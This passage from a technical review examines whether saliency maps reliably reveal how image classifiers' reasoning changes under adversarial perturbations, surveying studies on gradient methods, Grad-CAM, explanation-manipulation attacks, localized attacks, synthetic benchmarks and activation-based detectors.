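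In a deep network the shares would usually be uneven, and a pixel's share can differ from the amount the margin would fall if that pixel were restored. For example, if the margin is the product of two pixel values, $m = x_1x_2$, and both move from 0 to 1, the margin rises by 1 and each value receives a share of one half. Restoring either value to 0, however, removes the whole rise. To claim that a group of pixels was necessary for the new label, a researcher has to restore those pixels and run the classifier again.

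This attribution also measures the effect of the perturbation, not the support for the label. If an attack changes every pixel, the map may well cover the whole image even when most of the network's support for "gibbon" still comes from the panda's face.

### From linear models to networks with rectifiers

Networks built from weighted sums and rectifiers are piecewise linear. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) explains that fixing which rectifiers are on and which are off reduces the network to a linear model. Images that share an on/off pattern form a linear region, within which the gradient of every logit is constant. As in the worked example, an attack that stays within one linear region can therefore flip the label while leaving every fixed-class gradient map unchanged.

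*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) distinguishes these linear regions from decision regions, the sets of images that receive the same label. A perturbation can cross a decision boundary without switching any rectifier, or switch many rectifiers without changing the label. A fixed-class gradient map can therefore change without the label changing, or vice versa, even if one attack often changes both.

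Curvature governs how far the map moves. For a smooth logit with matrix of second derivatives $H_c$,

$$\nabla z_c(x+\delta) - \nabla z_c(x) = \int_0^1 H_c(x+\alpha\delta)\,\delta\,d\alpha.$$

A linear model has no curvature, so the difference is zero. In a network with rectifiers, all the curvature is at the boundaries between linear regions, and the difference is the sum of the jumps at every boundary the perturbation crosses. A change of 2/255 to each of 150,528 values has a Euclidean length of about 3.0, which is long enough to cross many boundaries even though no single pixel visibly changes. Random noise of the same length may also cross many.

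*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) analyses a network small enough to follow by hand. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a rectifier to each response and sums the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units whose filter windows cover it are active. Pixels within a uniform area have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient. The pattern changes at edges, so they stand out in the map.

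In the same network, a small perturbation disturbs the map most where the image is flat. Suppose the filter subtracts a pixel's left neighbour from its right neighbour. At an edge where brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the response is 0.6. A perturbation of up to 2/255 per pixel can change that by at most 0.016, so the unit stays on. In a flat area the response is 0, and the slightest change can switch the unit off. The map then changes in the smooth background but not along the object's outline, whether or not the background matters to the label. This may be part of why gradient maps spread out under PGD in Kotyan and Vargas's experiments, though a deep network has many filters and no one has traced their result to this cause.

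A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps over the grid cells and passes the averages to a single linear layer, so Grad-CAM's weights for a class are that layer's weights for the class divided by the number of cells. They are the same for every image. Before Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, the map's cells add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant. An attack that raises the "gibbon" logit must therefore raise the total of the gibbon map before zeroing. But if the attack raises all cells in proportion, a figure that rescales each map to the same brightness will show no change.

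### Maps that hardly depend on the model

All of this assumes that the saliency method responds to what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested that assumption by destroying what the network had learned and measuring whether the maps changed.

The model-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down layer by layer, and compares each new map with the original. A variant randomises a single layer at a time, leaving the rest intact. The data-randomisation test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The model tests used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The data tests used the smaller networks.

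Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because they changed substantially as the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. When they ignored the signs, much of the similarity remained, and a viewer could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a reference, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradient is noise.

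These tests can rule out a method for a purpose, but passing them shows only that the method depends on the weights in some way, not that it locates the evidence for a label. If a map looks the same after the top layers have lost everything they learned, we can't infer anything about the decision from the map's stability under an attack. The results for integrated gradients also show the risk of comparing maps by eye, particularly maps of absolute values.

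Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain the failure of guided backpropagation. They start with a network that has one convolutional layer, with random weights, followed by rectifiers and a layer that computes the logits. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A random filter switches its unit on only if it points roughly the same way as the patch of image under it.
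2. The average of all the filters that a patch switches on therefore points in the direction of the patch itself.
3. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals from the logit, so these filters add up and do not cancel.
4. The sum over all patches approximates the original image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The plain gradient keeps both positive and negative signals, which cancel, and it produces noise for a random network. Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, are needed to bring the error of the recovered image below 0.1.

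For trained networks, they argue that the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, so the recovery is partial but still nearly the same for every class. This part of the argument is looser because it relies on two units in VGG-16's first fully connected layer having similar histograms of weights, and units with similar histograms can still respond to different patterns. Their measurements on 10,000 ImageNet photographs support the conclusion more directly, since maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much less under guided backpropagation than under the plain gradient. Gu and Tresp object that the sizes of the scores still carry class information.

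Nie and colleagues also used an FGSM attack to change VGG-16's label for a panda to "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly and the guided backpropagation map hardly at all. They take this as further evidence that the gradient reflects the decision and guided backpropagation reflects the image. The inference about guided backpropagation is sound, because the image barely changed. The gradient result is less secure as evidence about the attack, because their maps explain the predicted class by default. Some or all of the change could come from explaining a different class, as in the linear example.

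### Gradients that can change while predictions do not

Passing the randomisation tests does not protect a gradient map from a different problem. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

$$\tilde z_c(x) = z_c(x) + g(x) \quad\text{for every class } c.$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit gains the term $\nabla g$, which can be anything. In the linear example, if $g$ is the sum of the pixel values in the top left corner, the maps for both classes now highlight that corner, though the corner has no more influence on the label than before. The gradient of the loss does not change either, so FGSM and PGD would find the same perturbations in both versions of the network. A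 $g$ whose slope differs between the clean and altered images could make a fixed-class map change under attack without affecting the attack or the label.

Subtracting two logits removes the problem because $g$ cancels. This is a stronger reason to prefer a contrastive map than how the map looks. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with Grad-CAM on a picture containing a soccer ball. Altering a network in this way strongly distorted the maps computed from logits but did not change those computed from the final probabilities.

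Contrastive gradients have their own weakness, because a function's slope can change a lot while its value barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a small, rapid wave to the loss. A wave with height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the output by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by 10. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore have very different gradient maps, even when the maps are computed from the quantity that determines the label.

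These constructions show what is possible but not what training produces. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why ordinary networks have such orderly gradients. They propose that a classifier implicitly contains a model of what images of each class look like, and that logit gradients reflect this model. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and made versions whose implicit model fitted the data better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest and measured the loss of accuracy. Maps from the better-fitting version were best at identifying unimportant pixels, even for the ordinary network, where they did better than that network's own gradients. If this account is right, a gradient map for "gibbon" partly describes what would make the picture more typical of gibbons, which need not be what separated "gibbon" from "panda".

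### Limits on what any attribution can establish

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for a large group of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

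The theorem concerns a user who looks only at a pixel's score and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near the image, for example that changing the pixel matters or that it does not. Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed rates of correct answers when one or the other hypothesis is true. For a sufficiently flexible class of models,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

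which is no better than ignoring the score and guessing at random. A one-pixel model conveys the reason. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 early on and is flat around the value 1 gives the pixel a score of 1, although small changes to it do nothing. A function that dips and returns to its starting height, rising steeply at the value 1, gives a score of 0, although small changes matter a great deal. The score depends on the whole journey from the baseline, so for any score there is a model with any local behaviour one likes.

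The theorem does not cover linear models, and the plain gradient reliably detects sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. Whether 2/255 is small enough depends on how much the network curves over that distance. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. For most pixels, it therefore applies to integrated gradients with a black baseline. If the path instead runs from the clean image to the altered one, the baseline is only 2/255 away, so the theorem covers only questions about even smaller changes.

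The guarantee concerns the worst model in a class, so the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks per dataset and changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. On images, integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME performed about as well as random guessing. Results were similar when the maximum change was as small as 1%, which is close to common attack budgets. But the experiment sampled single pixels, and a method that ranks them badly might still rank larger regions usefully.

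Other desirable properties can also conflict. Srinivas and Fleuret's earlier paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), proves that for piecewise-linear networks, no saliency map can in general both account for the model's output and depend on the image only through the linear piece it falls in. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are.

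Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question, then answering it by running the model many times on changed inputs. For adversarial examples, this means covering or restoring parts of the image and recording the margin.

### A contrastive version of Grad-CAM

Contrastive methods address one of these weaknesses, the term shared by all logits. A recent example comes from Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*. They leave Grad-CAM's procedure as it is but replace the logit $z_c$ with a difference,

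$$\Delta^c = z_c - \beta,$$

where $\beta$ summarises the logits of all the other classes. They try three summaries: the mean, the maximum, and a smooth compromise that gives the strongest rivals the most weight (log-sum-exp).

They tested the maps on manipulated networks, not on adversarial images. They fine-tuned four ImageNet classifiers for one epoch so that Grad-CAM would highlight the borders of every image, then measured how much each kind of map differed from the original network's. The figures are mean squared differences between maps scaled from 0 to 1, so lower is better.

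| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |

The mean version resisted the manipulation best on three networks but gave no protection on ConvNeXt. Piland and colleagues recommend it as the default, partly because on unmanipulated networks it nearly reproduces Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001. Subtracting the mean removes anything that all logits share, so a large shared term at this layer in unmanipulated networks would make the two maps differ. The problem that Srinivas and Fleuret describe therefore appears to be small for Grad-CAM in these four networks.

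The mean version's agreement with Grad-CAM is a drawback for studying an attack. Averaging over the 999 other ImageNet classes leaves almost no information about the one that lost its lead, so the mean version, like Grad-CAM, does not capture the competition between "gibbon" and "panda". The maximum version compares the chosen class with its strongest rival, and it differed much more from Grad-CAM on ordinary networks, by 0.03 to 0.09. But the strongest rival can change between the clean and altered images, so a comparison across an attack should fix both classes in advance and use the difference between their logits.

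### What each result licenses

A predicted-class map can move even when the computation has not changed, so its movement alone does not support a claim about distorted reasoning. If a fixed-class or contrastive gradient map moves, the network's response to small pixel changes has changed, which in a network with rectifiers means that some of them have switched. Different natural photographs also switch on different rectifiers, so switching alone does not show abnormal activity. The movement is evidence of relocation only with a noise control and a test that covers the newly bright region.

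What we can conclude from an unchanged saliency map depends on the method. Guided backpropagation maps are expected to stay the same under any small change to the image, so their stability is not evidence about the decision. If a contrastive gradient map stays the same with both classes fixed, the network weighs small pixel changes the same way around both images. This is consistent with ordinary processing but does not rule out abnormal activity, because even within a single linear region, where the pixel gradient is constant, hidden units can move to combinations of values that no natural image produces.

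## Controlled tests where the answer is known

When an attack changes both the label and the saliency map, the change in the map is hard to interpret. Some researchers have therefore changed the map while holding the label fixed. Others have confined the attack to a known region, or trained a network to follow a known rule, so that they can check the map against a correct answer.

### Changing the map while the label holds

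Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that alter a saliency map as much as possible without altering the label. If $I(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $D$ measures how far apart two maps are, the search is

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x+\delta) = f(x).$$

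The procedure works like PGD, with $D$ in place of the loss. $D$ has three versions. The first lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest in the original map, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the third concentrates the scores in a region chosen beforehand. Each attack takes 300 steps and keeps the image with the largest $D$ among those that still receive the original label.

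In a network with rectifiers, the gradient map is constant within each linear region, so the search has no slope to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced each rectifier with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search. They then applied the finished perturbation to the original network.

One study tested three methods of mapping which pixels matter to a classifier's decision: plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores pixels by comparing each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image. The researchers used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with a compact network called SqueezeNet, and images from CIFAR-10. They changed each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ and compared the maps before and after, using the rank correlation of all pixels and the overlap between the highest-ranked ones. Random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$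 to every pixel served as a baseline. With all three methods, the researchers could change the map greatly while the label stayed the same. In examples where $\varepsilon$ was 8 steps on the 255-step scale, the bright areas moved from the object to places that a person would not consider relevant.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder task. They wanted to reproduce a particular map of their choosing and to preserve the network's whole output, not only its label. Starting from an image $x$ with output $g(x)$ and a target map $h^t$, they adjusted the altered image $x'$ to minimise

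$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the map closer to the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. In one case, a photograph of a dog was perturbed until its map matched that of a cat photograph. In another, the map showed a sentence stating that the explanation was manipulated.

The main experiment used VGG-16 and 100 randomly chosen ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. These were the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution. The last two pass relevance scores or modified gradients back through the layers. The altered images closely resembled the originals, and their maps closely resembled the target maps. The network gave every altered image the same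 label as its original, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results on three other networks and on CIFAR-10.

A small perturbation designed to change a guided backpropagation map can still change it greatly, so we can't expect these maps to stay the same under every small change to the image.

### The curvature explanation

Here the gradient maps change while the label stays the same, the reverse of what happened with the linear classifier in the previous section. The maps change because of curvature, which a linear classifier lacks.

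Dombrowski and colleagues consider the surface in pixel space formed by all the images for which the network gives the same output. The gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker can move an image along the surface without changing the output. If the surface is flat, the gradient keeps its direction, but if the surface bends sharply, even a short move can change the gradient's direction a lot.

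A two-pixel image shows this. Let the score be the distance of the pixel values from the point (0.5, 0.5). At (0.51, 0.5) the score is 0.01 and depends only on the first pixel, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0.5, 0.51) the score is also 0.01, and the gradient is (0, 1). Each pixel value has changed by 0.01, or about 2.5/255, and the gradient map has moved entirely from the first pixel to the second.

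For networks with softplus units, their theorem limits the movement. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images on the same surface, then

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0).$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the images along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature in the area, $\beta$ sets how closely softplus approximates a rectifier, and $C$ depends on the weights. In the two-pixel example, the surface is a circle of radius 0.01, so its curvature is 100. The path along it is 0.0157 long, which gives a limit of 1.57. The gradient changes by 1.41. The theorem applies to any single output, so it should also cover a contrastive map computed from the difference between two logits.

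A smaller $\beta$ flattens the bends. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the maps on a copy of the network with softplus units and a $\beta$ of about 1, without changing the classifier. This recovered the original maps from the manipulated images for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but needs a larger perturbation to alter it.

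The recovery suggests that the manipulation alters fine detail in the slope of the score but not its broader trend. The recovery is weaker evidence about the reasoning, because the smoothed network is not the one that classified the image.

Training can also change a network's gradient maps with little effect on its predictions. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that a function's values on a lower-dimensional surface do not determine its slopes at right angles to that surface. If natural images lie on such a surface, two networks can agree on all of them and still produce different gradient maps. By contrast, *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports a training method that made gradient maps for handwritten digits much harder to manipulate, with little effect on accuracy.

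### A simpler attack, and random noise again

Both of these attacks need the network's weights and many steps. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, use only the predictions and maps that a system returns, and alter the image once. Their attack works as follows:

1. Find the class that the network ranks second for the image, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
2. Take a photograph that the network assigns to that second class with high confidence.
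3. Draw the saliency map of that photograph and select a share of its highest positive scores.
4. Blend the selected colour values into the original image with a small weight $\alpha$.

They tested ImageNet photographs on ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They measured the change in a map as the sum of absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the original map's total, so the figure can exceed 100%. They also reported the effect of Gaussian noise for every setting. The table gives results for the smallest weight, $\alpha = 0.03$, with 10% of the positive scores selected. The figures in brackets are average changes, in percentage points, in the network's confidence in its original label. The last column gives results for noise at a higher $\alpha$ (0.06 for ResNet-18, and 0.09 or 0.12 for ViT-B/16), chosen to match the attack's effect on confidence.

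| Network | Map | Attack | Noise, same setting | Stronger noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | gradient | 48.9% (1.09) | 40.1% (0.43) | 52.2% (0.93) |
| ResNet-18 | integrated gradients | 40.7% (1.04) | 38.7% (0.43) | 54.2% (0.93) |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 37.6% (1.06) | 35.4% (0.43) | 49.9% (0.93) |
| ViT-B/16 | gradient | 49.8% (0.75) | 23.6% (0.19) | 52.4% (0.75) |
| ViT-B/16 | integrated gradients | 37.9% (1.13) | 13.1% (0.18) | 45.3% (1.01) |
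| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 71.9% (1.08) | 31.5% (0.18) | 84.8% (1.01) |

Pesce and colleagues write that their attack significantly outperforms noise at the same $\alpha$. That holds for the transformer, but on ResNet-18 the margin is small for two of the three methods. When they selected only 1% of the scores, noise changed the maps from those two methods more than the attack did. In every row of the table, stronger noise changed the map more than the attack did and had no greater effect on confidence, though it may have been easier to see.

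Random noise that moved ResNet-18's confidence by less than one percentage point changed its maps by about half. This makes it clearer that maps can change independently of the label, but it weakens the case that the attack causes the change. Without a noise baseline, a researcher who found a change of that size after PGD could not attribute it to the attack, as the NoiseCAM experiments also suggested for VGG-16.

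### Whether a moved map means moved reasoning

Researchers have also controlled the label and the map together, so neither a changed map nor an unchanged one reliably shows what the network did. This weakens the case for inferring distorted reasoning from a changed map, but an unchanged label does not show that the reasoning stayed the same.

If a score equals the larger of two numbers, 1.000 from a panda's face and 0.999 from the leaves behind it, its gradient map marks only the face. A perturbation that reduces the face's number by 0.002 lowers the score only to 0.999 but moves the whole map to the leaves. The map greatly exaggerates a tiny change. Both before and after the perturbation, covering either region would lower the score by at most 0.001, because the other region supports almost the same score.

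The opposite can happen in the linear classifier from the previous section. An attacker could raise both logits by 0.59 within the same budget of 2/255. The margin between the classes would stay at 1, and neither the probabilities nor the gradient maps would change. But if each half of the picture had contributed 0.5 to the margin, the left half would now contribute 1.09 and the right half −0.09. On the relocated-evidence reading, this is a change in reasoning that cannot be detected from the probabilities or the gradient maps.

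To identify which parts of the image the decision depends on, researchers therefore still have to cover regions and record the margin, because holding the output fixed cannot show this.

Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues optimised their perturbations to change the map, whereas PGD, an ordinary attack, optimises only the loss. These experiments therefore show that large changes in the map are possible within a small budget, but not that PGD usually produces them.

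### Attacks confined to one region

Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019), in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, confined each attack to a known region of the image. They took 112 photographs themselves, so that none could have been in the training data of the network, Inception v3. An algorithm divided each photograph into regions by colour, and they attacked up to ten of the largest regions one at a time. They used BIM to change pixels only inside the chosen region, always with "wolf spider" as the target label. After discarding failed attempts, they had 608 adversarial examples.

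Attacking different regions of the same photograph is a good design choice, because a method that always highlights the most prominent object would highlight the attacked region in some versions but not in others.

The test compared the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and LIME. It used LIME's top-ranked patch of similar pixels, then its top two, and so on up to twenty, and each time selected the same number of top-scoring pixels from each gradient method. This gave 12,160 comparisons for each method. The Jaccard index is the intersection over union of the selected pixels and the attacked region. The other measure, based on the Hamming distance, is the share of all pixels that a method correctly sorts into attacked and not attacked. The table gives each method's mean rank, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

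| Method | Mean rank, Jaccard | Mean rank, Hamming |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| LIME | 1.36 | 1.38 |

All three methods found a substantial part of the attacked regions and did clearly better than randomly chosen pixels. The ranks don't measure how much of the region each method found. LIME may have had an advantage because it selects whole patches and the attacked regions were also whole patches, although the two sets of patches came from different segmentation algorithms.

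Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, which is odd because its maps hardly depend on the network's weights. This may be because it highlights fine texture and edges, and an attack adds fine texture to the region it changes. If so, guided backpropagation could find the attacked region without revealing anything about the network's decision. Adding random noise of the same strength to one region would test this, but the study's only baseline was choosing pixels at random.

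Göpfert and colleagues also point out that all three methods selected pixels outside the attacked region, and that this need not be an error. The network bases its prediction on the whole image, and the attack only shifts that prediction from one label to another, so pixels outside the region can still contribute to both labels. Their test therefore has a known answer for where the image changed but not for where the support for "wolf spider" lies, and a method that located that support perfectly could still score badly.

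*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) provides a useful comparison because its localised attack is very hard to see. The attack alters a square covering 14% of the image, with no limit on the size of the change, but it directs the change towards textured areas and keeps each pixel's basic colour. On ImageNet, with "toaster" as the target, it succeeded on at least 99.1% of images for each of four networks. When 28 people with a background in machine learning viewed pairs of clean and attacked images, they picked out the attacked one in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for a version of PGD confined to a patch.

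They then checked whether the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the altered square, which by construction contained every changed pixel. It fell outside in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50, 81.3% on Swin Transformer Base, and 70.1% on average across the four networks. The peak of a Grad-CAM map is therefore a poor guide to where an attack changed the image.

These results conflict less with the localised attacks on Inception v3 than they seem to. A point chosen at random would miss the square about 86% of the time, so Grad-CAM's miss rate of 70% is still better than chance. But even that comparison may overstate how well Grad-CAM detects the attack. Dutta and Zhang used the clean image's Grad-CAM map for the true class to help decide where to put the square, so the peak may have been inside it before the attack. They do not report how often this happened.

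A peak outside the square is also hard to interpret. Each cell in the last layers of these networks draws on a large part of the picture, so a cell outside the square may still reflect the altered pixels. The peak could equally come from real features of the photograph that offer some support for "toaster", and we can't tell which from the map alone.

Saliency maps can still help locate regions where a network is easy to attack. *CAMERAS* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) reports that an attack needs a much smaller perturbation when it is concentrated on the regions highlighted by the paper's high-resolution maps. This is evidence that such maps identify sensitive pixels, but it does not establish that an attack elsewhere in the image would have changed which parts of the image the network relies on.

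### Networks trained to follow a known rule

With photographs, no one knows in advance what the network relies on. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, removed this uncertainty with artificial images and labels. Each 64-by-64-pixel image has a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. A small convolutional network learns the labeling rule from examples.

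In the two simple settings, the label depends on one object. For example, it is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In the five complex settings, the label depends on several objects. In one of these, if the small box is present, the label depends on whether the large box is also present, and if the small box is absent, it depends on the letter. To confirm that a network had learned the rule, the researchers tested it on new images with every relevant combination of objects.

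They measured the shares of a map's total score that fell on the objects that mattered for the label and on those that did not. A method succeeded on a type of image if more than half of the total fell on the objects that mattered. This threshold is demanding for small targets, since the large box fills only about 2.4% of the image. A gradient map that falls short of the threshold may still contain useful information.

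In the simple settings, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and the related DeConvNet did not. Several of these were used to compare maps before and after attacks. In the complex settings, the average fell for every method. Integrated gradients and two similar methods narrowly passed, and Grad-CAM fell further. The pattern was the same on AlexNet and VGG16, and complex rules still lowered the scores when the networks had been trained to resist PGD.

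Even when the network followed a simple rule, adding an irrelevant object to the picture moved part of the map's score onto that object. The network was still following the same rule, and the label did not depend on the new object. A difference between the maps for an original image and an attacked one therefore does not necessarily mean that the network used different evidence, though the change to the image in this test was plainly visible.

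Integrated gradients, among the best methods in the test, failed in the opposite direction. It highlighted nearly every object in the example images regardless of which rule the network had learned, so a viewer could not have told from the maps which objects mattered. If an attack switched a network from relying on one of these objects to relying on another, the map might look much the same.

When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst results got worse, and even for simple rules, every method fell far below the threshold on its hardest type of image. They treat their results on plain backgrounds as a rough upper limit on how well the methods would work in realistic conditions.

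One reservation about the gradient methods is that they measure how the output would change if single pixels changed slightly, while the known rule specifies which objects determine the label. A network that ignores the letter may still respond to a few extra white pixels beside it, because they could begin to form a box. The gradient would then correctly describe the network's sensitivity but misrepresent its rule, which is what matters for the question of distorted reasoning.

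### Detectors trained on saliency maps

If attacked images have unusual saliency maps, a second network should be able to learn to recognise those images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) trained such a detector in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*. They assume that a network with a wrong output has learned the wrong features and will also have a wrong saliency map. The detector receives an image and the gradient map for the classifier's output, and classifies the image as clean or attacked.

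They tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. The table gives the range of accuracies across four attacks: FGSM, two iterated versions of it, and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

| Data | Classifier, clean images | Classifier, attacked images | Detector, clean images | Detector, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 3–12% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 6–13% | 91–98% | 91–98% |
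| ImageNet, ten classes | 81–90% | 9–17% | 89–93% | 84–94% |

The detector works on attacks like those in its training data, but the maps may not be the reason. Its input includes both the image and the map, and the perturbation is present in both. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector only on the activity of the classifier's first layer, and it caught 99.0% of the adversarial examples. That layer responds to simple local patterns and comes well before the network's final classification. They report no accuracy for a detector given only the map.

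They added the map mainly to make the detector harder to fool. An attack designed to deceive both the classifier and the first-layer detector succeeded almost every time. They argue that existing attacks of this kind do not work directly when the detector also receives the map, because the attacker would have to keep the image and the map consistent. But Ghorbani and colleagues had already found a way to manipulate gradient maps, so the map may not offer much protection.

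Even if the map improves detection, the improvement may come only from the wrong label. The map explains the predicted class, so a picture of a dog misclassified as a hammer comes with a map for "hammer". The detector could use that mismatch, which would arise whether or not the network processed the image abnormally.

The classifier's ordinary mistakes test the premise that wrong decisions always produce recognisably wrong maps. If the premise held, the detector should have flagged many of the 19% of clean CIFAR-10 images that the classifier got wrong. For FGSM, however, it accepted 98% of all the clean images. If both figures come from the same test images, at least 17 of every 19 ordinary mistakes passed as clean. The detector had learned to recognise traces of an attack rather than wrong decisions in general.

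## Measurements of activity inside the network

Zhang and colleagues' detector could recognise almost all attacked images from the classifier's first-layer activity, so perturbations leave traces inside the network. To find out whether those traces are abnormal, researchers record the numbers that each hidden layer computes for a clean image $x$ and an altered image $x'$. If $h^l(x)$ is the list of numbers at layer $l$, the change at that layer is

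$$\Delta h^l = h^l(x') - h^l(x).$$

The perturbation changes the input, and each layer transforms the change it receives. If the label changes, activity in the last layers must also change to some extent, so a difference in activity alone is not evidence of distorted reasoning.

The new label determines only a small part of that difference. A ResNet-18 computes its logits as weighted sums of the 512 values in its last hidden layer. The margin between "gibbon" and "panda" therefore depends only on the activity's position along one direction, and an attack can move the activity anywhere along the other 511 without changing that margin. Suppose two hidden values are typically (10, 0) for pandas and (0, 10) for gibbons, and the larger one decides the label. Values of (2, 9) and (30, 37) both favour "gibbon" by 7, but only the first pair resembles what a gibbon photograph produces. Distinguishing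 these cases requires a comparison with natural images of the new class.

### How far a one-pixel change spreads

Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced the effect of changing a single pixel in CIFAR-10 images. The attack uses an evolutionary search to find a pixel position and colour that lower the network's confidence in the correct class. The changed pixel can be visible, so their results concern how local changes spread through the network more than how imperceptible ones do.

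Their propagation map for layer $i$ subtracts the altered image's feature maps from the clean image's and keeps the largest difference at each position:

$$PM_i = \max_k \big(FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k}\big).$$

A second version averages the differences over all the feature maps $k$. As printed, both formulas keep the sign of each difference, so the first would miss places where activity only rose, and in the second, rises and falls could cancel out. Elsewhere, Vargas and Su call the differences absolute, so the printed formulas may be incomplete.

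In one example, altering a single pixel changed a ResNet's label to "automobile". The resulting difference in activity started at one point and spread through the layers until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last feature map. In places it was nearly as large as the strongest activity in the original maps. The averaged difference stayed at about the same strength throughout the network and was concentrated in some of the feature maps.

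They then moved the altered pixel so that the attack failed. For a cat, the difference faded almost to nothing by the last layer. For a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and reduced the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but did not change the label. For an aeroplane, it spread similarly, but the confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

The pattern held across 1,000 trials, of which 318 succeeded and 682 failed. The average maps for the two groups were similar, although failed attacks tended to lie further from the centre of the image and to spread more evenly. The average size of the difference did not distinguish the groups either. A large change in hidden activity is therefore not a sign that the network's decision has gone wrong. A change of any size has no effect on the label if it is at right angles to the direction that determines the margin.

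The position of the pixel mattered more. The same colour change often worked on one of the eight neighbouring pixels, but rarely at a random position. Vargas and Su conclude that the vulnerability lies in receptive fields, the patches of the image that individual units respond to, rather than in single pixels. Propagation maps compare each altered image only with its own original, so they cannot show whether the image labelled "automobile" produced activity like that produced by an image of a real car.

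### Testing whether a difference matters

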